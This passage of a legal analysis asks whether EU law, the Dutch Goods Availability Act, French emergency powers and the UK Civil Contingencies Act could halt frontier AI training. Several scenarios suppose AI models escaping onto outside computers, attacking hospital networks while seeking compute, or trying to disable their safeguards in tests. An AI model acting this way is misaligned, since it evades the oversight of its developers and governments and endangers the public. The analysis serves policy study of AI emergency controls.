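Parliament can act quickly in an emergency, although the AI Act, which was based on Article 114, took more than three years from proposal to adoption. In March 2020, Parliament and the Council passed a law redirecting EU funds to the pandemic response 17 days after the Commission proposed it. The Paris company's lawyers would cite that law as evidence that Article 114 could be fast enough. The Council could reply that a law about spending is much easier to agree on than one about AI training, and that a developer with 17 days' warning could copy its weights to a computer outside the EU.

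The neatest solution might be for the Council to adopt a halt of a few months under Article 122 and for the Commission to propose a permanent law under Article 114 on the same day. According to Mańko, the Court took a similar view of Article 122's predecessor, finding that the Council could use it for a time but should later move to another legal basis.

### While the judges deliberate

The Paris company could go straight to the General Court. Companies usually struggle to challenge EU legislation directly, but measures under Article 122 are not formally legislation, because the Council adopts them without a legislative procedure. The company would probably need to show only that the regulation affected it directly and applied without further measures.

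Filing a lawsuit would not lift the halt, but the company could ask for a temporary suspension. It would have to show both a serious legal argument and harm that could not wait for the judgment. EU judges rarely count lost money as such harm, since a court can order compensation later. The company might do better to argue that it would lose its researchers or fall permanently behind its American rivals.

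Four years after the Council adopted the energy levy, the Court has yet to rule on whether it was valid. A six-month halt could end long before any final judgment. Ministers who doubted their legal position might still go ahead if they thought the danger was great enough, and accept that the EU might later owe the company damages. To win damages, the company would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of its rights, which is harder than showing that the Council chose the wrong article.

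## What can a single member state order that the EU cannot?

A member state can requisition a company's computers or forbid it to move its technology abroad. The Commission can do neither under the laws described so far. In 2025 the Dutch government used a law from 1952 to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker. France, where the AI company Mistral is based, has broader powers and could probably stop a training run in a serious emergency, but no EU government appears to have tried this.

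### What the treaties leave to the states

Unlike the EU, a member state does not need a legal basis in the treaties, only a power in its own law. EU law then limits how the state may use its power. If France stopped the Paris company from training a model, for example, it might be restricting the company's trade with other EU countries. Several articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allow such restrictions:

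- Article 36 lets states restrict trade in goods for reasons such as public security and the protection of life.
- Article 52 does something similar for the right to set up a business in another member state. It also applies to services, which include most access to AI models.
- Article 65 lets states restrict investment on grounds of public policy or public security.
- Article 72 protects states' responsibility for law and order from EU rules on borders, policing and criminal justice. It would matter little here because the EU regulates AI under its internal market powers.
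- Article 346 lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and protect those interests in the arms trade. France might use it to keep secret cyber tests from the Commission. A model sold to the general public is not a weapon in this sense, though a version built for the army might be.

These articles only help a government defend an order that its own law already allows, and none of them gives a minister any power over a company.

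### The Dutch order to Nexperia

Nexperia, which has its head office in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, issued it an order under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had invoked the Act since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

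Karremans explained his reasons two weeks later in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) cited unnamed people who said Zhang also planned to ship machines out of factories in Germany and the UK.

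The order barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to *Government intervention*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Normal production could continue. In a second letter, in November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs denied that the state had taken control of Nexperia and compared its role to a supervisor's.

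The Act itself is short. The original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952 ter verzekering van het beschikbaar blijven* (1952), lets a minister order the holder of any "goods" to:

- leave them as they are, where they are, or in their current use;
- make changes that the minister specifies;
- not consume or process them without permission;
- maintain them properly.

"Goods" include intangible things, so an order can cover patents and know-how. The Dutch government wrote in its notes on the 1952 bill that it included them to give the Act the widest possible scope. Inspectors may enter premises, with police help if necessary. If a company disobeys, the minister can have the work done at the company's expense and require its staff to help. The 1952 text set a maximum of two years in prison for deliberate disobedience. It also required the state to compensate companies for losses that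 an order caused.

The Act originally applied to war, the danger of war and related emergencies, but now covers preparation for emergencies in general. In written answers to MPs (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025), Karremans argued that a serious threat to economic security could count as an emergency, and that the emergency only had to be conceivable. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, noted that the Act neither explains the power to block company decisions nor sets criteria for using it. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

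### Who actually took control of Nexperia?

The day after the order, several Nexperia directors requested an inquiry from the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. In October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of the company's shares with an administrator. It ordered a full investigation in February 2026. The minister's order played no role in that decision, according to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

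The minister therefore obtained a veto, but the court was able to change who ran Nexperia because people inside the company had asked it to.

China responded on 4 October 2025 by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where the company cuts, packages and tests many of its chips. Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after China began approving exports again. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfers of production equipment or knowledge between its sites. The order was due to last at most a year, and the minister does not appear to have renewed it in September 2026.

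The parties are still in court. In January 2026 Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was seeking up to $8 billion through international arbitration (Techzine, *Nexperia live blog*). Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with penalties of up to €300 million (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Wingtech plans to appeal. Court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

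### What the case means for an AI developer

The Dutch government acted quickly and in secret. The order became public only on 12 October, when others disclosed it. Karremans had told Germany and the UK on the first day, partly so that officials there could help check that Nexperia's local factories complied.

An order like the one to Nexperia would suit a government that feared a developer was about to send its model weights abroad, because it covered knowledge as well as machines and weights are intangible. It also applied to the whole Nexperia group because the head office was in the Netherlands. But The Independent reported that Nexperia's headquarters had complained that its Chinese unit was ignoring instructions. A British or French minister could have the same trouble getting a developer's staff in California to comply.

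The Nexperia case is a poor precedent for a halt to research. Karremans wanted the company to keep making and developing chips in Europe, and designed the order so that its normal work could continue. Some of the company's directors also wanted Zhang removed, whereas the managers of a frontier developer would be more likely to oppose the government together.

On a literal reading of the Act, a minister might still be able to stop a training run, because chips are goods and a minister may control how a company uses them. But any such order must serve to keep goods available for an emergency, and stopping a dangerous model does not do that. A minister could lawfully reserve a data centre's chips for hospitals or cyber defence only if the hospitals or cyber defenders might need them. That would leave the developer without computers.

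### French emergency powers

French law has several emergency powers that could apply to the Paris company, none of them written for AI.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition under the Defence Code | A present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to national life, the population, French territory or the state's institutions | The cabinet; the prime minister alone if the case is urgent and national defence requires it | People, goods and services needed to counter the threat; no express power to stop an activity |
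| State of emergency under the law of 3 April 1955 | Imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or a public disaster | The cabinet for the first 12 days, then parliament | Searches, house arrest and the closure of meeting places; no express power to stop research |
| Prefect's emergency power | An urgent and actual or foreseeable threat to public order, health or safety that the prefect's ordinary means cannot deal with | The prefect, who represents the state in each département | Goods, services and staff, plus "any useful measure", which could include a halt |

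The Defence Code's rules on requisition, which Parliament rewrote in August 2023, are now the clearest basis in French law for an order to the Paris company. The government could requisition the company's data centre and engineers to test the unreleased model, or to help hospitals recover from a cyberattack. It would have to pay compensation. Refusing a requisition is a crime.

Requisitioning the chips would also end the training run, but the government may take only what it needs to counter the threat. If ministers planned to leave the chips idle, the company could argue that the government did not need them. Ministers might answer that holding the chips was the only reliable way to keep the model under control. French courts do not appear to have settled whether the government can requisition something just to stop its owner from using it.

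The 1955 law is better suited to finding out what a company is doing. During a state of emergency, a prefect can order the police to search business premises and copy data if the decree allows searches. But there must be serious reasons to think that someone who threatens public order and security uses the premises, and the police generally need a judge's permission before they can examine the data. The power to close "meeting places" is a poor fit for a laboratory and would not affect computers running elsewhere.

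A French prefect's power is the most promising for ordering a halt, though prefects have used it mainly to keep services going. During the strikes of October 2010, the prefect of Seine-et-Marne requisitioned workers at the Grandpuits oil refinery. A court suspended his first order because it covered nearly all the staff and would in effect have restored normal service. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, let a narrower second order stand. An order to stop one training run would likewise be safer from suspension than one that closed the whole company.

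The company could object that "any useful measure" means only measures that support a requisition, such as opening a locked building. If it lost that argument and still refused, those responsible could face six months in prison and a €10,000 fine. A developer could easily afford the fine, but the threat of prison might persuade its managers to comply. A prefect's order applies only within one département, so another prefect would also have to act if the company had computers elsewhere in France.

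### Acting without a specific law

The French government can sometimes go beyond its written powers. Since the First World War, French judges have accepted that exceptional circumstances may justify measures that would normally be unlawful. The prime minister relied on this doctrine in May 2024, when he blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during riots there. A state of emergency was in force, but the 1955 law governing states of emergency allows ministers to block only online services that promote terrorism.

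In April 2025, about ten months after the block ended, the Conseil d'État ruled that it had been unlawful. The court accepted that a government could block a social network in exceptional circumstances, but only if this was indispensable and lasted no longer than needed to arrange less drastic measures. The prime minister had imposed a total block with no fixed end, and had not made it conditional on there being no alternatives.

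A halt to AI training could meet this test if officials had strong evidence that a model was about to escape. They would have to explain why disconnecting the model from the internet was not enough, and limit the halt to the time needed to set up safeguards. The doctrine is less useful against a danger that builds over many months, because parliament would have time to pass a law.

### How far does EU law restrain France?

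The EU's Court of Justice reviews a government's claim that public security is at stake. In a 2000 case brought by the Church of Scientology, it held that the threat must be genuine and sufficiently serious, and must affect a fundamental interest of society. France lost because its rules did not make clear which foreign investments needed advance approval. A halt order to the Paris company should therefore specify exactly which work must stop and why.

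A member state cannot justify a restriction on purely economic grounds. In 1984 the Court accepted that Ireland could make fuel importers buy part of their supply from its only refinery, because a country without oil could not keep its essential services running. In 2023 it held that Hungary could not block the purchase of a quarry company to protect local supplies of gravel, sand and clay. France could more easily justify a halt to protect the power grid from attack than one to keep a French developer out of foreign ownership. If the Council had declared an emergency under IMERA, France would also have to respect that law's limits on national measures.

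The AI Act is a more specific obstacle, because member states cannot add stricter rules on matters the EU has fully harmonised. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from imposing "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act authorises them. Only the Commission can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. A French law requiring developers to get a licence before releasing such a model would probably be invalid.

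For unreleased models, the answer depends on whether the Act covers research before release, which is disputed. If developers are right that it does not, the Act has probably not harmonised that research and France is freer to regulate it, so the argument that protects the Paris company from the Commission could expose it to French ministers. Excluding an activity from an EU law does not usually prevent states from regulating it, so the company would have a weak case if it cited a recital on freedom of science to argue that the EU left research out to keep it free. It would have a better case that France was intruding on the Commission's job if Pistillo is right that the Act covers most internal deployment.

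France could also rely on Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which preserves the states' powers over national security. In 2020 the Court described threats to national security as those that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. A model capable of disabling banks and power stations could fit that description. But invoking national security would not free France from all scrutiny, as the Privacy International case showed. France's case would be strongest if it gave a single company a temporary order based on specific evidence of danger. A permanent French law on frontier research would be harder to defend because it would look much more like an alternative to the AI Act.

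France could probably enforce such an order long before the EU courts ruled on it. The Commission can sue a member state that breaks EU law, but these cases usually take years. The Paris company would do better to go to a French administrative judge, who can suspend an order within 48 hours if it seriously and obviously violates a fundamental freedom.

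## Could the UK's Civil Contingencies Act be used against an AI laboratory?

If an AI system were shutting down hospitals, British ministers could probably make emergency regulations the same day ordering its developer to stop the work behind the attack. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make such temporary regulations on almost any subject. Ministers appear never to have used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. It would be much harder to use against a laboratory whose research had not yet done any harm, because the Act requires an emergency that has occurred, is occurring or is "about to occur".

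Suppose the London laboratory is involved in one of three situations:

- An AI system built on its model is disabling hospital computers in several English cities, and surgeons are cancelling operations.
- Its unreleased model has copied itself onto computers that the company does not control. Nobody has reported any damage.
- AISI warns ministers that the laboratory is close to handing all of its research over to its model. Nothing has gone wrong so far.

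### What counts as an emergency?

Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. The event can happen abroad, so an AI system's escape from a data centre in California could qualify if it threatened people in Britain.

Damage to human welfare has a closed list of causes. The event or situation must involve, cause or be capable of causing at least one of these:

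- loss of life;
- illness or injury;
- homelessness;
- damage to property;
- disruption of a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel;
- disruption of a communication system;
- disruption of transport;
- disruption of health services.

The Act's list of harms does not include loss of human control over an AI system, stolen data or lost profits. Ministers would have to identify listed harms, such as deaths or power cuts, that could follow from losing control.

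In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions took some services offline after a cyberattack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). LBC reported that benefit payments continued and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data. If payments to millions of people had stopped, ministers could have argued that the attack had disrupted a supply of money. Theft of the department's records alone would probably not have been enough to invoke the Act.

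A secretary of state can extend the list if both Houses of Parliament approve, but only by adding the disruption of a particular supply, system, facility or service. The minister could add the disruption of cloud computing, but not "AI research that nobody can supervise", because such research is not the disruption of a service.

The damage must also be serious for the whole UK, for one of its four nations or for an English region. Part 1 of the Act, which requires councils, police forces and others to plan for emergencies, covers serious damage in any "place" in the UK. The difference in wording suggests that trouble at a single hospital would not justify emergency regulations.

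The terrorism category would rarely apply to an escaped model. UK law defines terrorism partly by its purpose, such as advancing a political or religious cause, and an accidental escape has no such purpose. The category could apply if terrorists used the model to attack hospitals.

### Who can make emergency regulations, and on what conditions?

The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them instead. Senior ministers are the prime minister, secretaries of state and Treasury commissioners, such as the chancellor. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet but could not make the regulations because he is a minister of state, a more junior rank.

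Section 21 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency. The need for them must be urgent.

Even when another law might already give ministers the power they want, they can meet the necessity condition if using that law would risk serious delay, if it might not be effective enough, or if lawyers could not establish in time whether it applied. The doubts about whether Britain's investment, export and cyber security laws cover AI training would therefore help ministers meet the condition. If Parliament later created a clear power to shut down AI systems, ministers would find it harder to justify using the Civil Contingencies Act in cases that the new power covered.

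The conditions produce different results in the three situations:

| | Hospital attack | Escaped model | Automation warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed harm | Disrupted health services, and probably deaths | Depends on what the model can do | Possible, but only after several further steps |
| Timing | Occurring | The escape has occurred | Disputed |
| Need for a halt to research | Depends on whether the research is feeding the attack | Stronger if the next model could escape in the same way | Strong, because the research is the source of the danger |
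| Urgency | Clear | Clear if the model is spreading or dangerous | Hard to show without a date |
| Main legal difficulty | Connecting the halt to the attack | Proving the threat | "About to occur" |

Ministers can most easily prove that there is an emergency during the hospital attack, but stopping research might do little to end the attack. Stopping research would help most after the automation warning, when an emergency is hardest to prove.

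### The hospital attack: would a halt help?

If criminals were attacking hospitals with a model that the laboratory released last year, ministers could order the laboratory to close the attackers' accounts and British data centres to disconnect any computers used in the attacks. Section 22 requires ministers to be satisfied that a measure is "appropriate" for controlling the emergency. They could hardly be satisfied that an order to stop training next year's model met this test, because it would not help the hospitals.

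The answer changes if the attack comes from inside the laboratory. For example, an unreleased model running experiments might get into hospital networks while looking for more computing power. Halting those experiments would be an obvious way to end the attack. If the model had been writing its successor's code, ministers could also stop the successor's training run, since the successor might behave the same way.

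### The escaped model: how dangerous is it?

Ministers could still act to limit the effects of a model's escape after it has happened, but they would have difficulty showing that the model threatens serious damage of a kind listed in the Act.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models in summer 2026 were serious security failures, but such incidents do not by themselves endanger lives or essential supplies. Emergency regulations based on those facts alone would probably have been unlawful.

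Emergency regulations would be easier to defend if AISI had tested the same model before it escaped and found that it could disable hospital systems without help. Ministers would not have to wait for the first hospital to fail, because section 19 covers a situation that "may cause" disruption. Evidence that the model was still making copies of itself would help show urgency.

Even then, an order to the laboratory would not switch off copies of the model running elsewhere. It could require the company to preserve its records of what the model did, help find the copies, and stop using the same software to train another model.

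### When is an emergency "about to occur"?

The automation warning is the hardest of the three cases. The Act does not define "about to occur", either as a number of days or as a probability.

Ministers could argue that they don't need the phrase, because an emergency is a situation that *threatens* serious damage and so can exist before any damage happens. If a company is already letting a model redesign its successor faster than staff can check the changes, ministers could say that the dangerous situation is occurring now.

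The company would reply that almost any risky activity would then count as an emergency. A factory that stores explosives could cause many deaths, but people would not normally say that it threatens them unless a fire had started nearby. Full automation of research might lead to a model that people cannot control, which might then attack something on the Act's list, but each step is uncertain. AISI's letter would help the company, because the directors stressed how unsure they were.

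The rest of the Act also favours the company. Under Part 1, public bodies must plan for what they would do if an emergency is "likely to occur", whereas Part 2 requires one that is "about to occur". Judges usually presume that Parliament means different things when it uses different words in the same Act, so "about to occur" probably means that the emergency must be close as well as likely. For example, if a city floods every ten years, another flood is likely but not necessarily about to occur.

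Official warnings about AI are often of the second kind. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that Narayan thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent breach of healthcare data in Australia. The Straits Times reported that the National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. These warnings are good reasons to plan, but they don't show that an emergency is about to occur.

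The government has also classed AI as a long-term problem. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of the main risks to the country, would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 edition treated the challenges of AI as a "chronic risk", an answer that a company's lawyers would quote in court.

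The best argument for reading the Act broadly is that it is meant to prevent emergencies as well as deal with their effects. AISI's directors warned that the signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it has begun. If so, ministers who had to wait for those signs could never use the power in time. A court might therefore accept a longer interval before the expected emergency for a danger that could become irreversible than for a flood.

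The Act's wording also gives ministers some protection, because the person making the regulations must be "satisfied" that the conditions are met, and judges tend to respect ministers' predictions about security. But courts can still overrule ministers. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against an education secretary who had said he was satisfied that Tameside council was acting unreasonably over its school plans. The judges found that the facts could not support his conclusion.

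A general warning like the letter of November 2026 would probably not be enough to justify using the Act. The letter did not identify a company that was about to lose control of a particular model, or when this might happen. Ministers would have a reasonable case if they learned that the London laboratory planned to give its model unsupervised control of its training systems on Monday, and that the model had tried to disable its safeguards in tests the week before. They would also need evidence, such as a successful attack by the model on a replica of a power company's network, that it could cause one of the listed harms.

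A company could weaken that case by pausing voluntarily. WSOC-TV reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety. A court might ask why ministers urgently needed to halt work that the company had already put off until January.

### What could ministers order?

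Once the conditions are met, the power is extremely broad. Regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could do, provided that ministers think it appropriate for dealing with the emergency. They can override existing legislation. Section 22 lists examples, several of which fit an AI laboratory well:

- banning "specified activities", which could include a training run or the in-house use of a model;
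- giving a minister or another named person the power to issue orders, even by word of mouth;
- requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property, with or without compensation;
- stopping people from entering or leaving a particular place;
- requiring a person or organisation to carry out a function;
- allowing the deployment of the armed forces.

Ministers could therefore halt the training run, take over the computers and direct the company to run safety tests. They could also order a cloud company to suspend the laboratory's account, or a data centre to cut off its power. Lawyers disagree about how far English law treats digital information as property, but ministers could require the company to hand over or delete the model's weights either way, because the list gives only examples.

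This power goes much further than the EU laws that apply in a supply crisis. It is also more flexible than the French power to requisition a data centre, because ministers could ban the training without claiming that they needed the chips for something else.

However, the power has territorial limits. The regulations must specify which parts or regions of the UK they cover. The Act expressly allows them to apply to some areas of sea, such as British fishing waters, but does not mention conduct in other countries. A court would probably conclude that the regulations cannot govern what the laboratory's American parent does in California. The regulations could still forbid staff in London to send instructions to computers there.

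### What the regulations cannot do

Section 23 requires the effect of each provision to be in due proportion to the part of the emergency it addresses. Ministers therefore could not ban all AI research in Britain to stop one model from attacking hospitals. Such a ban would also cover a university team that uses a small model to study proteins.

The regulations can create only minor offences, which must be tried in a magistrates' court or its Scottish equivalent and carry a maximum sentence of three months in prison. Magistrates in England and Wales could also impose an unlimited fine, but the limit in Scotland is £5,000. The threat of prison might deter a manager, but ministers would do better to rely on physical control where they could, because a company cannot keep training on chips that the police have disconnected.

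Ministers also cannot use the regulations to amend Part 2 or the Human Rights Act. This prevents them from using one emergency to remove the limits on their powers in the next. A court can quash the regulations because the law treats them as secondary legislation, even when they override an Act of Parliament.

### A halt regulation in plain words

Suppose the London laboratory's model has escaped and AISI has shown that it can disable hospital systems. The regulations might provide that:

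1. The emergency is that this model is running on computers outside the company's control and threatens health services in London.
2. The home secretary is satisfied that the Act's conditions are met, that these rules are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights, and that an Order in Council would take too long.
3. The regulations apply in London.
4. Nobody there may train the model or its successor, use either of them for research, or instruct a computer elsewhere to do so.
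5. Staff may continue work to find the escaped copies or defend against them, and research that does not involve either model.
6. The company must keep its logs and saved weights, isolate any copies it still controls, and give AISI access to them.
7. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.
8. A minister must appoint a coordinator for London.
9. The rules end after 30 days, or sooner if the home secretary decides that the danger has passed.

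The opening statements are compulsory, and so is the coordinator, even if the regulations concern only one company. Section 24 requires a coordinator for every region covered, because Parliament expected emergencies in which many local bodies would have to work together. If the regulations also covered Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, ministers would normally have to consult the devolved authorities but could skip this if time was short.

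The company would probably challenge the ban on training a successor, arguing that the successor had not escaped and threatened nobody. Ministers would need to explain how the successor was connected to the escape. For example, the escaped model might have written part of the successor's training code, or the company might not yet have found the flaw that let the first model out. The ban would be easier to defend if it ended as soon as engineers had checked the code and repaired the flaw.

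A regulation responding to the automation warning would need a different opening statement, which would be difficult to write. Ministers would have to specify the serious damage that automation threatened and explain why they believed that damage was close, because "The company may soon automate its research" does not describe an emergency.

### Could engineers be made to work?

On paper, ministers could order the laboratory's engineers to test the model or help trace its copies, because the Act allows regulations to give a named person a duty and require that person to perform it. Human rights law generally bans forced labour, but it makes an exception for work required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community.

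The Act does not let ministers impose military service or ban strikes or other industrial action, so they could not make it a crime for the engineers to strike. It does not expressly protect an engineer who resigns alone. However, a rule against resigning would be severe, and the company's lawyers would ask whether ministers could have found someone else to do the work.

AISI might be able to provide staff instead. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Ministers could requisition the computers and have AISI run the tests, with only a few of the company's engineers to explain how the systems work. This would be less practical for the London laboratory than for a company with its computers in Britain, because AISI might need access to machines in the United States.

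### Thirty days at a time

Regulations lapse no later than 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse early unless both Houses approve them within seven days of being put before Parliament. If Parliament is on a long break, it must return within five days of the regulations being made.

Parliament has more control over emergency regulations than over most secondary legislation, which it can usually only accept or reject. If both Houses agree, they can amend or end the regulations at any time. Either House can also end them by withholding its approval in the first week, so a government with a large majority in the Commons would still need the support of the Lords.

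When the 30 days are over, ministers can make new regulations, and the Act does not limit how often they do this. Each time, the conditions must be met and both Houses must vote again. If ministers had imposed Anthropic's six-week delay, they would have needed two sets of regulations, and a six-month halt would take seven.

This system suits the hospital attack, which engineers might end within days. It may also suit the escaped model, although tracing every copy could take longer. It suits the automation warning poorly because the danger would last until researchers found a reliable way to supervise the model. By the third or fourth renewal, the company could question whether an emergency was still "about to occur" after months without one.

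The expiry of the regulations does not undo what officials have already done. If officials had deleted the only copies of a model's weights, for example, the company could not get them back on day 31. But the London laboratory's parent would probably have copies in the United States, and a court would expect strong reasons for destroying something so valuable when officials could have stored it securely instead.

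For a longer halt, ministers could use the first 30 days to get an ordinary Act through Parliament. That Act could set its own duration, impose heavier penalties and use a clearer test than "about to occur".

### What has the government said about using the Act for AI?

The closest official statement seems to be about cyberattacks in general. In October 2025 an MP asked whether the Act was adequate to respond to them. Jarvis (2025), in *Cybercrime*, answered that the legislation was "deliberately broad ranging" and that a review in March 2022 had found it still met its objectives. He did not mention AI or say whether ministers could use emergency regulations against a company whose software had caused an attack.

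The AI minister's later statements leave the question open. In March 2026 he told an MP that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In his October statement, he said the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, including how to establish what had gone wrong and contain the risks, but he did not identify the legal powers it would use. ITPro reported that he also promised that month to use "every power at our disposal". Those powers would include Part 2 if its conditions were met.

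Others doubt that existing powers are sufficient. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI because, he said, the government lacked a clear statutory power to order a shutdown. The government rejected the idea. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). That objection is about whether a shutdown would work, and leaves open whether ministers already have the power to order one. Clement-Jones has a point about clarity, because although Part 2 could support a shutdown during an attack on hospitals, neither ministers nor AI companies can be sure how much earlier it applies.

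An earlier proposal by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would not have helped with the automation warning either. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but only if an AI system had already contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The 2004 Act is broader on this point because it allows ministers to act shortly before an emergency.

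Legal advice on the question may exist, but it is unlikely to become public. In July 2026 an MP asked how often departments had consulted the government's senior legal advisers about the lawful use of emergency powers in civil emergency planning. The government replied that, by convention, ministers do not reveal whether those advisers have given advice or been asked for it (UK Parliament, 2026).

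Crick's *Whole-of-society resilience* (2026) reports that the government is carrying out its five-yearly review of the Act and has invited public comment. The government could use the review to explain when it would consider an AI emergency to be "about to occur". The explanation would not bind a court, but developers would learn from it what evidence might lead ministers to act.

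## Why did the UK not use the Civil Contingencies Act during COVID-19?

On 2 March 2020, three weeks before the first lockdown, ministers decided not to use the Civil Contingencies Act because they thought they had time to pass a new law. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 later that month, but ministers imposed the lockdown by regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984.

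The official notes to the 2004 Act give an epidemic as an example of an emergency, so the decision not to use Part 2 during COVID-19 raises doubts about whether ministers would ever use it. Governments used Part 2's predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, 12 times, most recently in 1974, according to the Bennett School (2020), a policy institute at Cambridge University.

### The decision of March 2020

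On 5 February 2020, COBR, the committee through which ministers manage national emergencies, asked for an emergency Bill, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, published in November 2025. Officials already had a draft Bill for an influenza pandemic, prepared as a result of Exercise Cygnus in 2016. On 10 February ministers made the first coronavirus regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, so that officials could screen and detain arriving travellers who had symptoms.

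The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that then handled emergency planning, wrote a note on the 2004 Act for COBR's meeting on 2 March. Officials expected infections to peak in about eight weeks, which left enough time to pass a Bill. They doubted that a worst-case forecast would satisfy the Act's urgency condition, and warned that a court could strike down regulations made under it. Their political objections were that Parliament would have to vote repeatedly and that the first use of the Act "might be seen as an overreaction or failure to prepare". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, was told in a separate briefing that using the Act would "signal lack of grip".

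The same briefing recorded that Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House of Commons, preferred to use Part 2 of the Act, and he was among the ministers who tried to reopen the decision before the lockdown. In public, however, he defended the decision, telling MPs on 19 March that the Act would not have worked because the government had known about the problem too early.

The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill that day. MPs first debated it on Monday 23 March, and it became law on Wednesday 25 March. Johnson announced the lockdown that Monday evening, but the Bill contained no general lockdown power. The lockdown regulations came into force on 26 March, after Parliament had left for its Easter break, and MPs did not debate them until 4 May.

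| | 1984 Act | Coronavirus Act 2020 | 2004 Act, Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the pandemic | Lockdowns, face coverings, self-isolation | Extra health staff, furlough payments, protection from eviction, video court hearings | None |
| First vote in Parliament | Within 28 days for urgent regulations, not counting long breaks | Before it became law | Within 7 days of ministers putting regulations before Parliament |
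| Later votes | None required unless ministers made new rules | In the Commons every six months, on all the temporary powers together | In both Houses on new regulations, at least every 30 days |
| Could Parliament amend the rules? | No | Yes, while it was a Bill | Yes |
| Could a court quash them? | Yes | No | Yes |

### The reasons ministers gave

Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in April 2020 that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 was for "an unexpected bolt from the blue" and not a developing threat, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020). Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, called the Act a last resort and said ministers should pass a Bill instead if they had time.

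In November 2020 Johnson gave the Commons another reason, saying that ministers could use the 2004 Act only if they had no suitable power elsewhere, and that the 1984 Act already gave them clear powers to impose restrictions. This is a better argument for the lockdown rules than for the Coronavirus Act, which the government had introduced because existing laws were insufficient.

Edward Argar, a health minister, said the 2004 Act could not have provided everything in the Coronavirus Act. He was right about at least the provisions that allowed criminal courts to hold more hearings by video, because emergency regulations cannot change criminal procedure.

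### The case for using the Act

Within days, Andrew Blick of King's College London and Clive Walker of the University of Leeds objected that by discarding the 2004 Act, the government had "evaded its important safeguards" (April 2020 article, quoted in History & Policy 2020). Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021) developed the argument in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, pointing out that the Act does not exclude emergencies that were foreseen. The planning duties in Part 1 would make little sense if Part 2 covered only unforeseeable emergencies.

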